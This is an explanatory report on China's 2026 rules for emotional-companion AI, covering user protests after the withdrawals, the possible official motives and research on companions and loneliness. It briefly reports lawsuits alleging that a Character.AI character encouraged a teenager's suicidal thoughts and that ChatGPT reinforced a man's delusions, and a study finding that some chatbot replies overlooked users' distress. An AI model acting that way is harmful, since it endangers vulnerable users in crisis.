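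This help was generous, but accepting it could mean letting a stranger read years of intimate conversation. It also reached only users who found the right group and could follow the instructions. Yuan and colleagues therefore want providers to supply basic tools and stable documentation, so that users can save a companion without depending on volunteers.

Users protested by contacting customer service, emailing companies and circulating templates for complaints. Some cancelled subscriptions or uninstalled the apps, and Fu reports a campaign that urged users to phone the authorities and the companies. On social media, users promoted hashtags and called for boycotts. Lists of suggested actions included leaving bad ratings in app stores and complaining to consumer-protection and telecoms authorities.

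When users wrote to official bodies, they described the loss in legal terms. They claimed the removal infringed their consumer rights, disposed of their digital assets excessively, and cut a core service without their agreement. Some also appealed to the courts.

The Measures give these claims limited support. They offer no basis for demanding that a companion continue, but from 15 July the duty to allow copying strengthened complaints about lost records. A claim under general consumer law might also be harder to make because the chatbots had been largely free. Someone who had paid for a service that then ended would have a simpler argument, but one user who sought a refund found the contact channel no longer available.

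One protester urged others to keep withholding their money because she believed the provider was monitoring the scale of the reaction. It is unclear how the authorities and courts answered the complaints. ByteDance and Alibaba did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment.

### The quarrel over Maoxiang

Users disagreed most sharply over Maoxiang, ByteDance's other app. Some Doubao users called for mass bad reviews of Maoxiang, reasoning that hurting one ByteDance product would put pressure on the whole company. Others called people who moved there "traitors" to their original companions. Some users rejected the word, and some apologised for having stigmatised those who had moved.

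Maoxiang's users protested that they had done nothing to cause the shutdown. They and the people who created Maoxiang's characters had put years of feeling and work into their own relationships, which a successful campaign might endanger. Several people on other platforms agreed that anyone who wanted their own attachment respected should respect other people's.

Some opponents of the campaign had more practical reasons. They thought that fighting among users would weaken everyone's case, or that outside attention would lead regulators to act against the remaining apps. Yuan and colleagues distinguish these arguments from the moral one because the practical arguments would no longer hold if attacking Maoxiang turned out to be safe and effective. They found no agreement among users in the end and could not establish whether any of these appeals changed what people did.

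The plan could have backfired. If bad reviews had made Maoxiang less valuable, ByteDance could have restored Doubao's agents, but it could also have decided that companions were not worth the trouble.

### Grief over updates, and Replika in 2023

Before the Measures existed, people in China were already mourning AI partners lost for other reasons. Yang's South China Morning Post article *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media*, published before the April announcement, describes users who wrote eulogies for partners that had become colder after a system update or disappeared when a server closed. They called the experience "cyber widowhood".

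The best-studied case is Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the app's developer to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The company removed the feature for users everywhere. As in China, the change followed a regulator's action but went beyond what the order required, and the company decided its form.

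Julian De Freitas, Noah Castelo and colleagues used the Replika update as a natural experiment in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), which Nature Human Behaviour published in 2026 as *Mourning the loss of AI companions*. This was possible because users had not chosen the change. Many users came to feel that their companion was no longer the same one, even though its name, account and history were still there. This feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion than of the "original".

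Users' reactions to a real event don't establish whether a perceived change in their companion caused their grief, because people who are already grieving may be more likely to say that it has become a different companion. De Freitas and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, which supported the same explanation. In further studies, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and said they would mourn losing it more than losing other products. The participants already used companion apps, so the results do not describe everyone who talks to a chatbot.

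Replika's users kept their accounts but found their companions changed, while Doubao's users lost access to theirs in the Chinese withdrawals and then found changed versions elsewhere. Both groups made very similar complaints, and both distinguished the original companion from a copy. This supports the idea that people mourn when they no longer recognise a particular character, whether or not the service is still running.

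In March 2023, Replika also let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. Chinese users who kept their old accounts in the hope of a similar reversal had some reason to do so, at least until ByteDance's October cutoff.

Yuan and colleagues cite other research on how people respond to the loss of a companion. Jaime Banks found that people understood it as a deletion, a departure or a death. Rachel Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that reactions depend on how final the ending seems, whom people hold responsible, and whether they get a chance at closure. The July shutdowns were hard on users by those criteria. Doubao's three months of read-only access made it unclear whether the ending was final, and most people could not tell whether to blame the company or the state.

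Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that users recover only when others acknowledge their distress, which society generally does not do. She wants platforms to offer ways to mourn, save memories and move characters. Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest read-only archives and farewell features, but say these still need testing. They would make the farewells optional, which matters because a farewell might have comforted Li Linlin, while Luo Mengmeng spent her last night with her companion avoiding one.

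## Why China acted: stated reasons, birth rates and social control

Many people who lost an AI companion in July suspected that the government had acted because it wanted them to marry and have children. No known official statement about the Measures gives that reason. Officials cited concerns about minors, health, information security and ethics, while some foreign coverage pointed to the state's habit of supervising private life. The evidence for these explanations varies widely in quality, and more than one may be true.

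### What officials said

A CAC official explained the Measures on 10 April, the day the five bodies issued them. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the official said human-like AI was spreading quickly in cultural communication, childcare and companionship for older people. The official was concerned that it might harm minors, make online information less secure, damage users' health or safety, and lead to deeper ethical problems. China Daily's *Policy Digest 2026-04-15* (2026) lists similar concerns.

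Neither list mentions emotional dependence by name, although several articles of the Measures deal with it. It is presumably one of the "deeper" problems. On 15 July Economic Information Daily also wrote of deep-seated risks and gave users' emotional dependence as its example. Fu reports that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had written in April about harm to mental health and real-life relationships.

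Article 1 lists the purposes of the Measures as healthy development, national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. The 2023 rules on generative AI open with almost the same words, so this list is weak evidence of why China regulated companions in particular. The laws that Article 1 cites are better evidence. Both sets of rules cite the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but the Measures also cite the regulations on protecting minors online. Together with the ban in Article 14, this makes the protection of minors the best documented of the official reasons.

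National security, a stated concern, is relevant to AI companions because people tell them things they would not put in an email. If a clerk in a defence ministry complained about work to an AI girlfriend every evening for a year, the provider's servers could hold a fair account of the office's staff, projects and quarrels. Item 3 of Article 8 forbids content that draws out state secrets, work secrets, trade secrets or private information. Article 16 requires encryption and access controls, which would help protect whatever the clerk volunteered. These duties fit the stated concern well, but protecting secrets would not require reminders every two hours.

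Officials also wanted the industry to grow. The CAC official promised to balance development and security, and Article 6 supports home-grown algorithms and chips as well as new uses for companions. Chen Liang, who heads the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Economic Information Daily that the Measures would push companies away from maximising immersion and "stickiness" and towards healthier products with clearer limits.

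### The American suicide cases

Concern about emotional dependence entered Chinese policy some months before the draft. In September 2025, a leading Chinese standards body published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which catalogues AI risks and ways to manage them. The framework, as quoted by China Daily, warned that human-like products can make users emotionally dependent, which then "shapes their behavior and creates social and ethical risks".

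Singer and Sheehan trace that entry largely to events in the United States. After a teenager in Florida killed himself, his mother sued the companion company Character.AI and Google, alleging that he had become deeply attached to an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties later settled. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man in Connecticut who murdered his mother and then killed himself. China had no case with comparable publicity, but people in Chinese policy circles often cited the Character.AI case. Singer and Sheehan say this attention led the standards body to include dependence in the framework, and that the December 2025 draft addressed the same concerns.

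Other observers give compatible accounts. Jia and Long wrote in their note on the draft that extreme incidents reported in the media had made the government's need to regulate more urgent, but they did not name a country. Angela Zhang told Fu that the psychological risks seen in the United States gave China a strong incentive to tighten its rules. Yolanda Ma, a fellow at the British research programme ERA, cited the American suicides as an example of what Chinese regulators try to prevent, and described a tradition of paternalistic regulation.

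Chinese interest in the American cases continued after the Measures were final. In July 2026, *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Fudan University think tank, examined American policy on AI companions and discussed the Character.AI lawsuit. It appeared too late to influence the Measures, but it confirms that Chinese specialists treat the American cases as relevant to their own debate.

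The American cases probably did matter, since they came before the rules and the sources agree. They best explain the crisis duties. Item 2 of Article 8 forbids content that encourages or glorifies suicide, Article 13 requires providers to intervene in a crisis, and Article 23 requires them to assess how well they do so. The cases explain less well why the rules also limit dependence in adults who are in no danger, since a regulator who wanted only to prevent deaths could have stopped at crisis intervention.

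China may have borrowed some of its methods from America too. The commentary *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen* (2026) reports that Jeremy Daum noticed that parts of the Measures closely resemble a Californian law. Singer and Sheehan had seen similar overlaps in the draft and thought they might not be a coincidence, because Chinese AI specialists follow American regulation closely. If China did copy a clause, that wouldn't prove it shared the motive behind it, but the clause would be harder to explain by China's birth rate.

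### The birth-rate explanation

China's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row, to 1.405 billion, according to The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026). Harry Craigie (2026), a research assistant at the University of Technology Sydney, notes that annual births have roughly halved since 2016, when the one-child policy ended. The government has responded with measures including a national subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about 530 dollars) a year for each child under three.

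Many Chinese users saw a connection to birth rates. Song Wenxin, the designer in Chengdu, told Fu that any virtual app gets banned if it absorbs women so much that they don't have children. She added that she did not want children herself.

Foreign newspapers made the same connection. ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing wants people to stop dating machines and start having babies. The Journal quoted Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan. *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026) gives a fuller version of the quotation, in which Sheehan says officials dislike the idea of much of the population having deep relationships with chatbots that "could take them out of the marriage market".

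This is an outside expert's reading of what officials think. It also differs in emphasis from Sheehan's February analysis with Singer, which attributed the draft to concerns about addiction and suicide and didn't mention marriage or births. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026), the Guardian likewise wrote that the authorities feared AI might worsen loneliness, unemployment and "singledom", but it didn't attribute this to any particular official.

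The birth-rate explanation is somewhat plausible, because a government that wanted more marriages would worry about women who choose AI boyfriends over dating people. *Women are falling in love with AI chatbots* (2026), Business Standard's republication of a February 2026 New York Times article, describes Phoebe Zhang, a 21-year-old psychology student with two AI boyfriends. She had gone on more than 200 dates over the past year and narrowed the suitors down to these two, and she thought dating other people too troublesome. ThePrint reports that the Chinese market leans towards women who want AI boyfriends, while AI girlfriends dominate Western markets.

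But their accounts suggest that people often turn to companions because they are not dating. Mercury Lu, a 24-year-old who works for a games company in Shanghai, told the newspaper that she had neither the time nor the energy to date. Rose Luqiu, who teaches journalism at Hong Kong Baptist University, said the apps offer emotional support that many women find hard to get from men. The commentary on AI boyfriends makes a similar point about housework, emotional labour and the expectations placed on mothers. A woman who avoids marriage for those reasons may still not want to marry after losing her chatbot.

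Craigie also cites a Tencent Research Institute survey of people aged 18 to 40. More than 70% of users said they had formed an emotional connection with an AI companion, and 56% turned to AI about things that were difficult to discuss, while 14.4% preferred to confide in a person. The figures Craigie cites do not measure whether people are giving up on marriage.

The timing also rules companions out as a main cause of the decline. The population began to shrink in 2022, before Zhumengdao or Maoxiang existed. Maoxiang and Xingye together had about 9.3 million monthly users in December 2025, less than 0.7% of the population, though the share among young women must be higher. The New York Times, citing the data firm Sensor Tower, reported that their downloads had also fallen by about 95% from the previous year's peak. Some users had probably moved to general chatbots. None of this rules out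 that officials feared what companions might do to marriage later.

### Do the rules look like population policy?

The ban on virtual partners would be an odd choice if births were the main concern, because it covers people under 18, and the legal minimum age for marriage in China is 20 for women and 22 for men. Adults may keep a virtual partner, and those who lost theirs in July did so because of companies' decisions. The Measures also treat an adult's AI boyfriend no more strictly than an AI friend, although only the boyfriend is an alternative to a husband. The ban could be meant to stop a habit from forming early, but that would fit a concern about mental health equally well.

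Article 6 encourages AI companionship for older people. This is only weak evidence against a demographic motive, because concerns about birth rates don't apply to that age group, but it does show that the government has no general objection to AI companionship. The article may also serve a demographic purpose, because an ageing country has fewer people to care for its old. The Guardian reports that China is promoting AI in many sectors to relieve this kind of pressure.

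The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan is harder to reconcile with the birth-rate explanation. As Dong and Wang quote it, the plan calls for faster development of "companion type" (陪伴型) AI applications, along with those that raise efficiency, and does not restrict the phrase to older users. They also quote a 2017 national AI plan that called for assistants capable of emotional interaction. If the government saw companions chiefly as rivals to marriage, it is unlikely to have asked companies to build more of them four months before drafting the Measures. However, different departments do pursue conflicting aims, and "companion type" could refer more to talking toys and care robots than to AI boyfriends.

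Neither the National Health Commission, which leads on birth policy, nor the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers marriages, signed the Measures. They could have influenced the text without signing it, but at least one of them would probably have signed a rule that was openly about births.

The closest thing to an official link between AI companions and birth rates is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns about emotional dependence and also says that AI is "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education" (China Daily's translation). But that sentence is about AI in general, and the framework treats emotional dependence as a separate risk. The two passages also seem to have different origins. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) shows that the framework's first edition already contained nearly the same line about fertility, while Singer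 and Sheehan connect the warning about companions with the second edition and the American lawsuits.

No known official document says that AI companions reduce births or that the Measures are meant to raise them. It is reasonable to suspect such a motive because the government openly promotes childbearing, but this is an inference. Concern about marriage may well have made some officials more willing to support the rules, but it does not explain the rules' contents well.

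### Social control

The social-control argument is mostly implied in the coverage. It combines two arguments, one about what a companion may say and the other about what the state could learn about the person talking to it.

Item 1 of Article 8 is the obvious evidence of speech control. It forbids content that endangers national security or honour, incites people to subvert state power or split the country, spreads "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own), or violates core socialist values. The list also includes illegal religious activity, ethnic hatred, pornography, gambling and rumours. These bans apply even to private conversations between a person and a program. The New York Times found that companions sometimes changed the subject or said they could not discuss a topic, and that notices about blocked messages interrupted chats.

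The core prohibitions predate the Measures. Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an English text of the 2023 rules, lists them in Article 4, including those on subversion, separatism and harm to national security. They apply to every generative AI service offered to the Chinese public, so AI companions would have had to avoid the same political subjects even if the drafters had left out item 1. The item is good evidence that the state controls what AI says, but it gives almost no indication of why the state wrote special rules for companions.

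The argument about monitoring is stronger because more of it is new. Providers must notice extreme emotions and signs of dependence, and they will know who many of their users are. Article 10 requires them to keep network logs as the law provides. Article 29 requires them to cooperate with inspections, which the police and other authorities may carry out. Article 16 forbids them to pass users' conversations to third parties unless another law provides for it or the user clearly agrees. An official with the right legal powers might therefore obtain a record of a user's private conversations, perhaps with a judgement about the user's state of mind.

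That is a serious risk whatever the regulators intended, but it is mixed evidence of their intent. The Measures do not require companies to send officials individual users' chats or emotional scores, and the security assessment covers the service as a whole. The drafters also removed the explicit duty to assess each user's emotions. Geopolitechs describes the overall change between versions as a shift from high-risk users to high-risk services and functions. If the aim had been to watch individuals, one would expect the opposite. Article 16 also gives users a way to delete their chat histories. A regulator who mainly wanted to read those histories would have had little reason to include this, although the duty to keep logs limits how much deletion achieves.

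The Chinese government had already limited minors' gaming and restricted phones in schools. In 2021 the CAC also ordered platforms to abolish celebrity popularity rankings and stop minors from spending money to support their idols. Fandom is the closest parallel to AI companionship, because companies profit from a one-sided attachment in both. These precedents show that the state is willing to intervene in how people spend their free time and whom they become attached to, but not whether it does so to protect people, keep order or shape their values. Officials may not separate those aims as sharply as their critics do.

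Xin describes something similar with approval, saying that China asks designers to build social values into the AI. A critic could use nearly the same words as an accusation. Both accept that the state has taken on this role, but they disagree mostly about whether it should have it.

### Documented, inferred and overlapping motives

Officials' stated reasons are documented, and each corresponds to duties in the Measures, but officials may also have had reasons they did not state. The other explanations rely on inference to varying degrees.

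| Explanation | Present evidence | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting minors and mental health | Documented in official statements and in the duties themselves | Enforcement that concentrates on manipulation and harm |
| Data and national security | Documented, though Article 1 uses a stock formula | Cases in which a companion app leaked or drew out secrets |
| Steering the industry | Documented in Article 6 and the "AI Plus" plan | Public money or contracts for approved kinds of companion |
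| American suicide cases | Credible accounts by analysts; effect on the drafters inferred | Drafting papers that cite the cases |
| Raising the birth rate | Inferred from general population policy | An official text linking companions to marriage, or stricter rules for adult romance than for friendship |
| Controlling political speech | Documented, but older than the Measures | New political bans that apply only to companions |
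| Watching people's emotions | Inferred from what providers must be able to detect | Routine reporting of individual users to the authorities |

One provision can serve several of these purposes. Article 10 forbids providers from aiming to replace social contact. A psychiatrist could support that to help lonely patients, and an official worried about population could support it because social contact can lead to marriage. Someone concerned with public order might want citizens to have families and colleagues who notice when they are in trouble. Five bodies had to agree on the wording of the Measures, but they could do so for different reasons.

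## Whether AI companions ease or deepen loneliness

The Measures treat damage to a user's real relationships as one of the main dangers of an AI companion. Many people who lost a companion in July said it had supported them when nobody else would listen. Both views could be right, because starting to use a companion, using it heavily and losing it may have different effects.

### Psychologists and therapists on record

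Very few practitioners have commented publicly on the Measures by name, so their views are a poor guide to what their professions think. Wang Zhechen, an associate researcher in psychology at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults may not use AI the most but are more likely to become attached to it. Wang said this is because AI is always available, endlessly patient and unfailingly compliant.

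Unnamed experts cited in the same Xinhua report warn that long periods of "conflict-free" communication with AI could weaken people's ability to handle real relationships, which fits Wang's point about compliance. A friend may be tired, disagree, or want to talk about their own day, and people learn to cope with that through practice. Someone who gets used to a companion that never makes such demands might find friendships harder.

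Amy Sutton, a British therapist at Freedom Counselling, is more worried about taking companions away. In TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*, published in August 2026, she blames loneliness partly on the decline of pubs, community centres and youth clubs, and says that banning apps that bring relief may only push the problem elsewhere. She thinks AI fills a vital gap for those repeatedly failed by other people or health services, and might also let them practise being open before they risk it with a person.

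Sutton says most AI tools do not help users move on from them, because companies design them to bring people back. She wants more regulation, but also attention to why people turn to AI. Her account of club closures and stretched services mainly concerns Britain, and China's circumstances may differ.

TechRadar's earlier article, *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships*, also says in its headline that therapists think the ban is "for the best". The only therapist it quotes is Sutton, from a May interview about a British user who had fallen in love with ChatGPT, and her quoted remarks do not endorse the Chinese rules.

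Some people who are not clinicians share some of Sutton's concerns. Chen Yu, the Fudan doctoral student, told Sixth Tone that users may crave a lasting experience of being understood because they struggle to find it in real life. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (2026), the journalist Phoebe Zhang describes a woman who said that people called her melodramatic when she complained of her misfortunes, and that only AI listened. Zhang wants policymakers to consider how to support people who seek that kind of comfort.

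### Does starting to use a companion help?

A conversation with an AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a short time. The clearest evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, online workers rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing.

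Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the AI chat and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the human chat. YouTube made no significant difference, and loneliness rose by about five points among people who did nothing. The standardised effects, which divide the change by the spread of people's scores, were 0.25 for the AI and 0.24 for the human, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Each of these four groups had only 37 to 58 people after exclusions. The human partner was a stranger, so the result does not mean that an AI companion is as good as a friend.

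In a second experiment, the 314 people who completed a week with the companion talked to it for 15 minutes a day. Their loneliness fell by about six points per session on average, an effect size of 0.20. Loneliness also declined over the week in a control group of 362 people who only reported how lonely they felt, so the general downward trend cannot be attributed to the companion. De Freitas and colleagues compared the control group's scores with scores taken right after a chat, so it is unclear whether the relief lasted until the next morning.

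In a third experiment, researchers gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same language model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 with a formal assistant, but did not fall with a bot that could do little more than arithmetic and grammar. Feeling heard accounted for much of the difference. This suggests that a general assistant may be a poor substitute for a lost companion, although the assistant in the experiment was deliberately unemotional and Doubao's assistant may be warmer.

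A Chinese study by Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), published in the psychology journal 心理学报, tested an AI counsellor in a two-week randomised trial with 202 members of the general public. Users improved in depression, anxiety and loneliness compared with a control group. A human-like version reduced loneliness more, while a less human-like one reduced stress more. The result suggests that a human manner can have benefits as well as risks, although a self-help counsellor has a different purpose from a virtual boyfriend.

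Longer trials of companionship are less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. They measured loneliness in a person's life overall, using statements such as being "no longer close to anyone", so a nightly chat could easily relieve a bad evening without changing a person's answers. The trial was also small enough to miss an effect the size De Freitas and colleagues measured.

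Participants who saw Replika as more human reported a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. The measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so a larger impact could be a good one.

The largest trial is British and is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,028 adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 talked to it once and returned a month later. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by directly adjusting its internal activity. They set five levels of what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, which included humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user.

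Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological and social health. The warm versions were 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment grew over the same period. People who talked to the warm versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month, even as their sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" continuing while "liking" fades.

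This is the best experimental support for China's concern about AI inducing dependence, because the researchers assigned warmth at random and found that it increased attachment. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, so a rule aimed only at extreme flattery could miss them. However, a few points of extra sadness fall far short of addiction, and people can be attached to something that does them no harm.

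These trials do not show how a companion compares with the human contact it might replace. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion. The review notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may have had no memory between sessions. If the result holds, lonely people would do better texting with a volunteer, where one is available, than with a chatbot. But Song Wenxin, the designer in Chengdu, told Fu that not everyone has enough support in real life.

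### Does heavy use do harm?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial people cite most often on this question. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

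On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less (regression coefficients of −0.02 for both). Everyone in the trial used AI, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended lonelier (0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (0.10), even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels.

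Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. As in an ordinary survey, the link between heavy use and loneliness may therefore exist because lonely people use chatbots more.

Comparing how lonely heavy users and other people are can give a misleading picture of a companion app's effect. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and the app has no effect on loneliness. If 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use it heavily, the heavy users will be 60 lonely people and 80 others. A survey would find that 43% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 16% of everyone else. Even if the app then ended loneliness for a quarter of the lonely heavy users, 32% of heavy users would still be lonely, twice the rate among everyone else.

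Fang and colleagues measured loneliness at the start, which removes part of this problem but does not account for changes during the study. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier, without the extra use causing the loneliness.

The randomised comparisons in the same trial are more reliable, and not all of them support the idea that confiding in AI makes people dependent. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier than discussing topics they chose freely (0.03), but less emotionally dependent (−0.06). Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by about nine points compared with political debates. The results may conflict because the studies used different measures. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included taking the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with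 it, while Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

Participants in both trials also spent little time with the AI compared with the people who lost companions in July. The heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, while the postgraduate in Kunming talked to her companion, Scaramouche, for more than five hours a day.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the best study of longer-term use. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Intensive users tended to remain so and to rely on the characters more for companionship later. This matters for the Chinese rules because it suggests that people can drift into a relationship with a chatbot they did not first use for company.

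People who kept up strong engagement reported lower well-being, a measure that covered life satisfaction, mood and support as well as loneliness. Zhang and colleagues think this is mainly because users spent less time with other people. In their model, use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time with others. One standard deviation more in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplied together, these imply a tiny loss of well-being through reduced time with others, roughly 0.02 standard deviations.

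This route is also unlikely to be the main one. After the researchers accounted for time with others, the remaining link between intensity and well-being was −0.06, about three times as large as the part that ran through this route. The remaining link was not statistically significant, but that does not show it was zero. The follow-up survey also measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. Someone who had moved to a new city might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more because of the move. In addition, 63% of the original participants were missing from the follow-up. The researchers adjusted for known differences between those who returned and those who did not, but could not rule out other differences.

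杨, in Beijing Review, cites two-year Finnish research on nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions can ease loneliness but linked long-term use with more anxiety and depression. The magazine gives no effect sizes, and this link also doesn't show whether long-term use leads to anxiety and depression or the reverse. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) similarly summarises the wider research as showing that companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people who already lack support.

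Together, the studies make it plausible that heavy use harms some people, but they do not establish how much of that harm the companion causes. There is even less direct evidence that easy conversation erodes the ability to handle conflict. The most relevant experiments, on sycophantic AI, tested only brief exchanges. A proper test would follow how people handle disagreements over years. Sutton's hope that companions could teach people to open up to others needs the same kind of long-term test.

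### Does losing a companion help or harm?

None of these trials took a long-standing companion away from someone who wanted to keep it. The closest was the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. They had used it for less than a month and had joined a study with a fixed end, so people who had kept a companion for two years could plausibly react much more strongly.

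Other evidence comes from services that closed or changed. After the Replika update of 2023, many users mourned. Yuan and colleagues also cite research on the end of Moxie, a social robot for children whose provider had encouraged attachment without preparing users for the robot's withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, by Kelly, Moore and colleagues, discusses the sudden loss or decline of AI tools that people use for mental health. It is a viewpoint article from a team in a Massachusetts psychiatry department and does not concern the Measures.

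On this evidence, attached users are very likely to feel distressed in the short term after a forced removal, but how they will feel six months later is much less clear. Some might see more of their friends, as regulators presumably hope, while others might stay at home with nobody to talk to, or find another app.

Data on people who chose to give up a companion cannot settle whether companions ease or deepen loneliness. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using the chatbots. They may have stopped because they had met someone or made new friends, in which case their lives would have improved anyway. Users who lost their companions on a date set by ByteDance had no such reason to be doing better.

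No known study has measured loneliness, mood or contact with other people among Chinese users before and after July 2026. Yuan and colleagues studied what users wrote on RedNote, but did not assess their health or follow them over time. The removals could have served as a natural experiment, because Doubao's users lost their agents while Xingye's users kept their characters. But researchers would have needed to survey both groups before 15 July, because people's later memories of how lonely they were in June are a weak substitute.

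The table shows which of the three questions each study can address.

| Study | People and length | Starting to use AI | Heavy use | Forced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Online adults; 15 minutes to 7 days | Immediate relief | Not tested | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | 202 people in China; 2 weeks | Relief from an AI counsellor | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults; 21 days | No clear overall effect | Not tested | Not tested |
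| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 British adults; 4 weeks | No clear benefit; warmth increased attachment | Only brief daily use | Sadness as the study's end approached |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults; 4 weeks | No group without AI | Link with loneliness; cause unclear | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 American users at follow-up; about 12 months | All were already users | Link with lower well-being; cause unclear | Not tested |
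| Yuan and colleagues | Posts on RedNote; 4 months | Not tested | Not tested | Reports of distress, but no rates |

### Teenagers, isolated older people and people in crisis

The trials provide the least evidence about minors, the group regulators worry about most. The average participant was about 40 in the longer experiments by De Freitas and colleagues and in the ChatGPT trial, and the Character.AI study had no participants under 18. Researchers cannot assume that results from adults apply to a 14-year-old who is still learning how to make friends. The conflict argument is strongest at that age, but a child that age may also have a question that no adult around them will answer.

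American surveys show that some young people use AI for support. The review of hyper-attachment cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Just Security cites a study in the medical journal JAMA in which nearly one in five adolescents and young adults had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% found the advice helpful. That figure reflects users' opinions of the advice and does not show whether their mental health improved.

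The possible benefit is clearer for older people. Just Security puts China's population aged 60 and over at 323 million, more than half of them "empty-nest" (their children have left home). Many of these people have a spouse, friends or neighbours, so they are not necessarily lonely. The article also mentions research in which brief chatbot exchanges eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults.

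Older participants in the ChatGPT trial were somewhat more likely to become dependent, which is consistent with Wang's concern. But the participants' average age was 40, so the older ones were mostly in their fifties, not 80-year-olds living alone. An AI companion may displace very little human contact for someone who can no longer leave the house easily. A bigger worry is that families might visit less often because the AI seems to be keeping a parent company, but none of the studies here measured that.

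Average effects are a poor guide to how chatbots affect people in crisis. A drop of six points on a loneliness scale is minor for most people but could matter a great deal to someone in crisis. A poor reply could matter just as much. Fang and colleagues used software to classify ChatGPT's messages, and about 3% to 4% of those from the voice versions appeared to overlook a user's distress and fail to suggest contacting another person. The software can misjudge a message, but the finding is a reason not to treat a general chatbot as a crisis service.

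Suddenly removing a companion is also risky for this group. Yan Yongqi, the 19-year-old who felt she could not go on living, compared the announcement to being "told the date of my lover's death". Reactions like hers are a reason for providers to have human help ready before they switch off a character that some users rely on to get through the day.

### Gradual withdrawal

One alternative is to end these relationships slowly. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines posts about lost companions in five Reddit communities and argues that an ending becomes traumatic when a company cuts the connection without preparing users or letting them end it on their own terms. It finds that no major companion platform had designed a way to end the relationship. The people who posted may not be typical users, but that does not affect the finding about platforms.

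ByteDance gave users three months to save their records, but the characters stopped replying on the first day. A gradual withdrawal would let users keep talking to the characters, for less time each week, while they rebuilt contact with other people. Sun Hongyan recommends a similar approach for children who already depend heavily on AI.

The companion could help with this by joining conversations or activities with a user's partner, family or friends, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Encouragement alone may not be enough. In the ChatGPT trial, about 23% of the text version's messages reminded users of the value of human connection and 15% suggested social activities, yet people who used ChatGPT more socialised less.

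A slow ending could also make things worse. Sadness in the British trial increased as the end came closer, so users might spend all eight weeks of shrinking conversations dreading the last one. Some users would spend the time moving to another app. A company that earned money from the companion would have little reason to make the farewell work.

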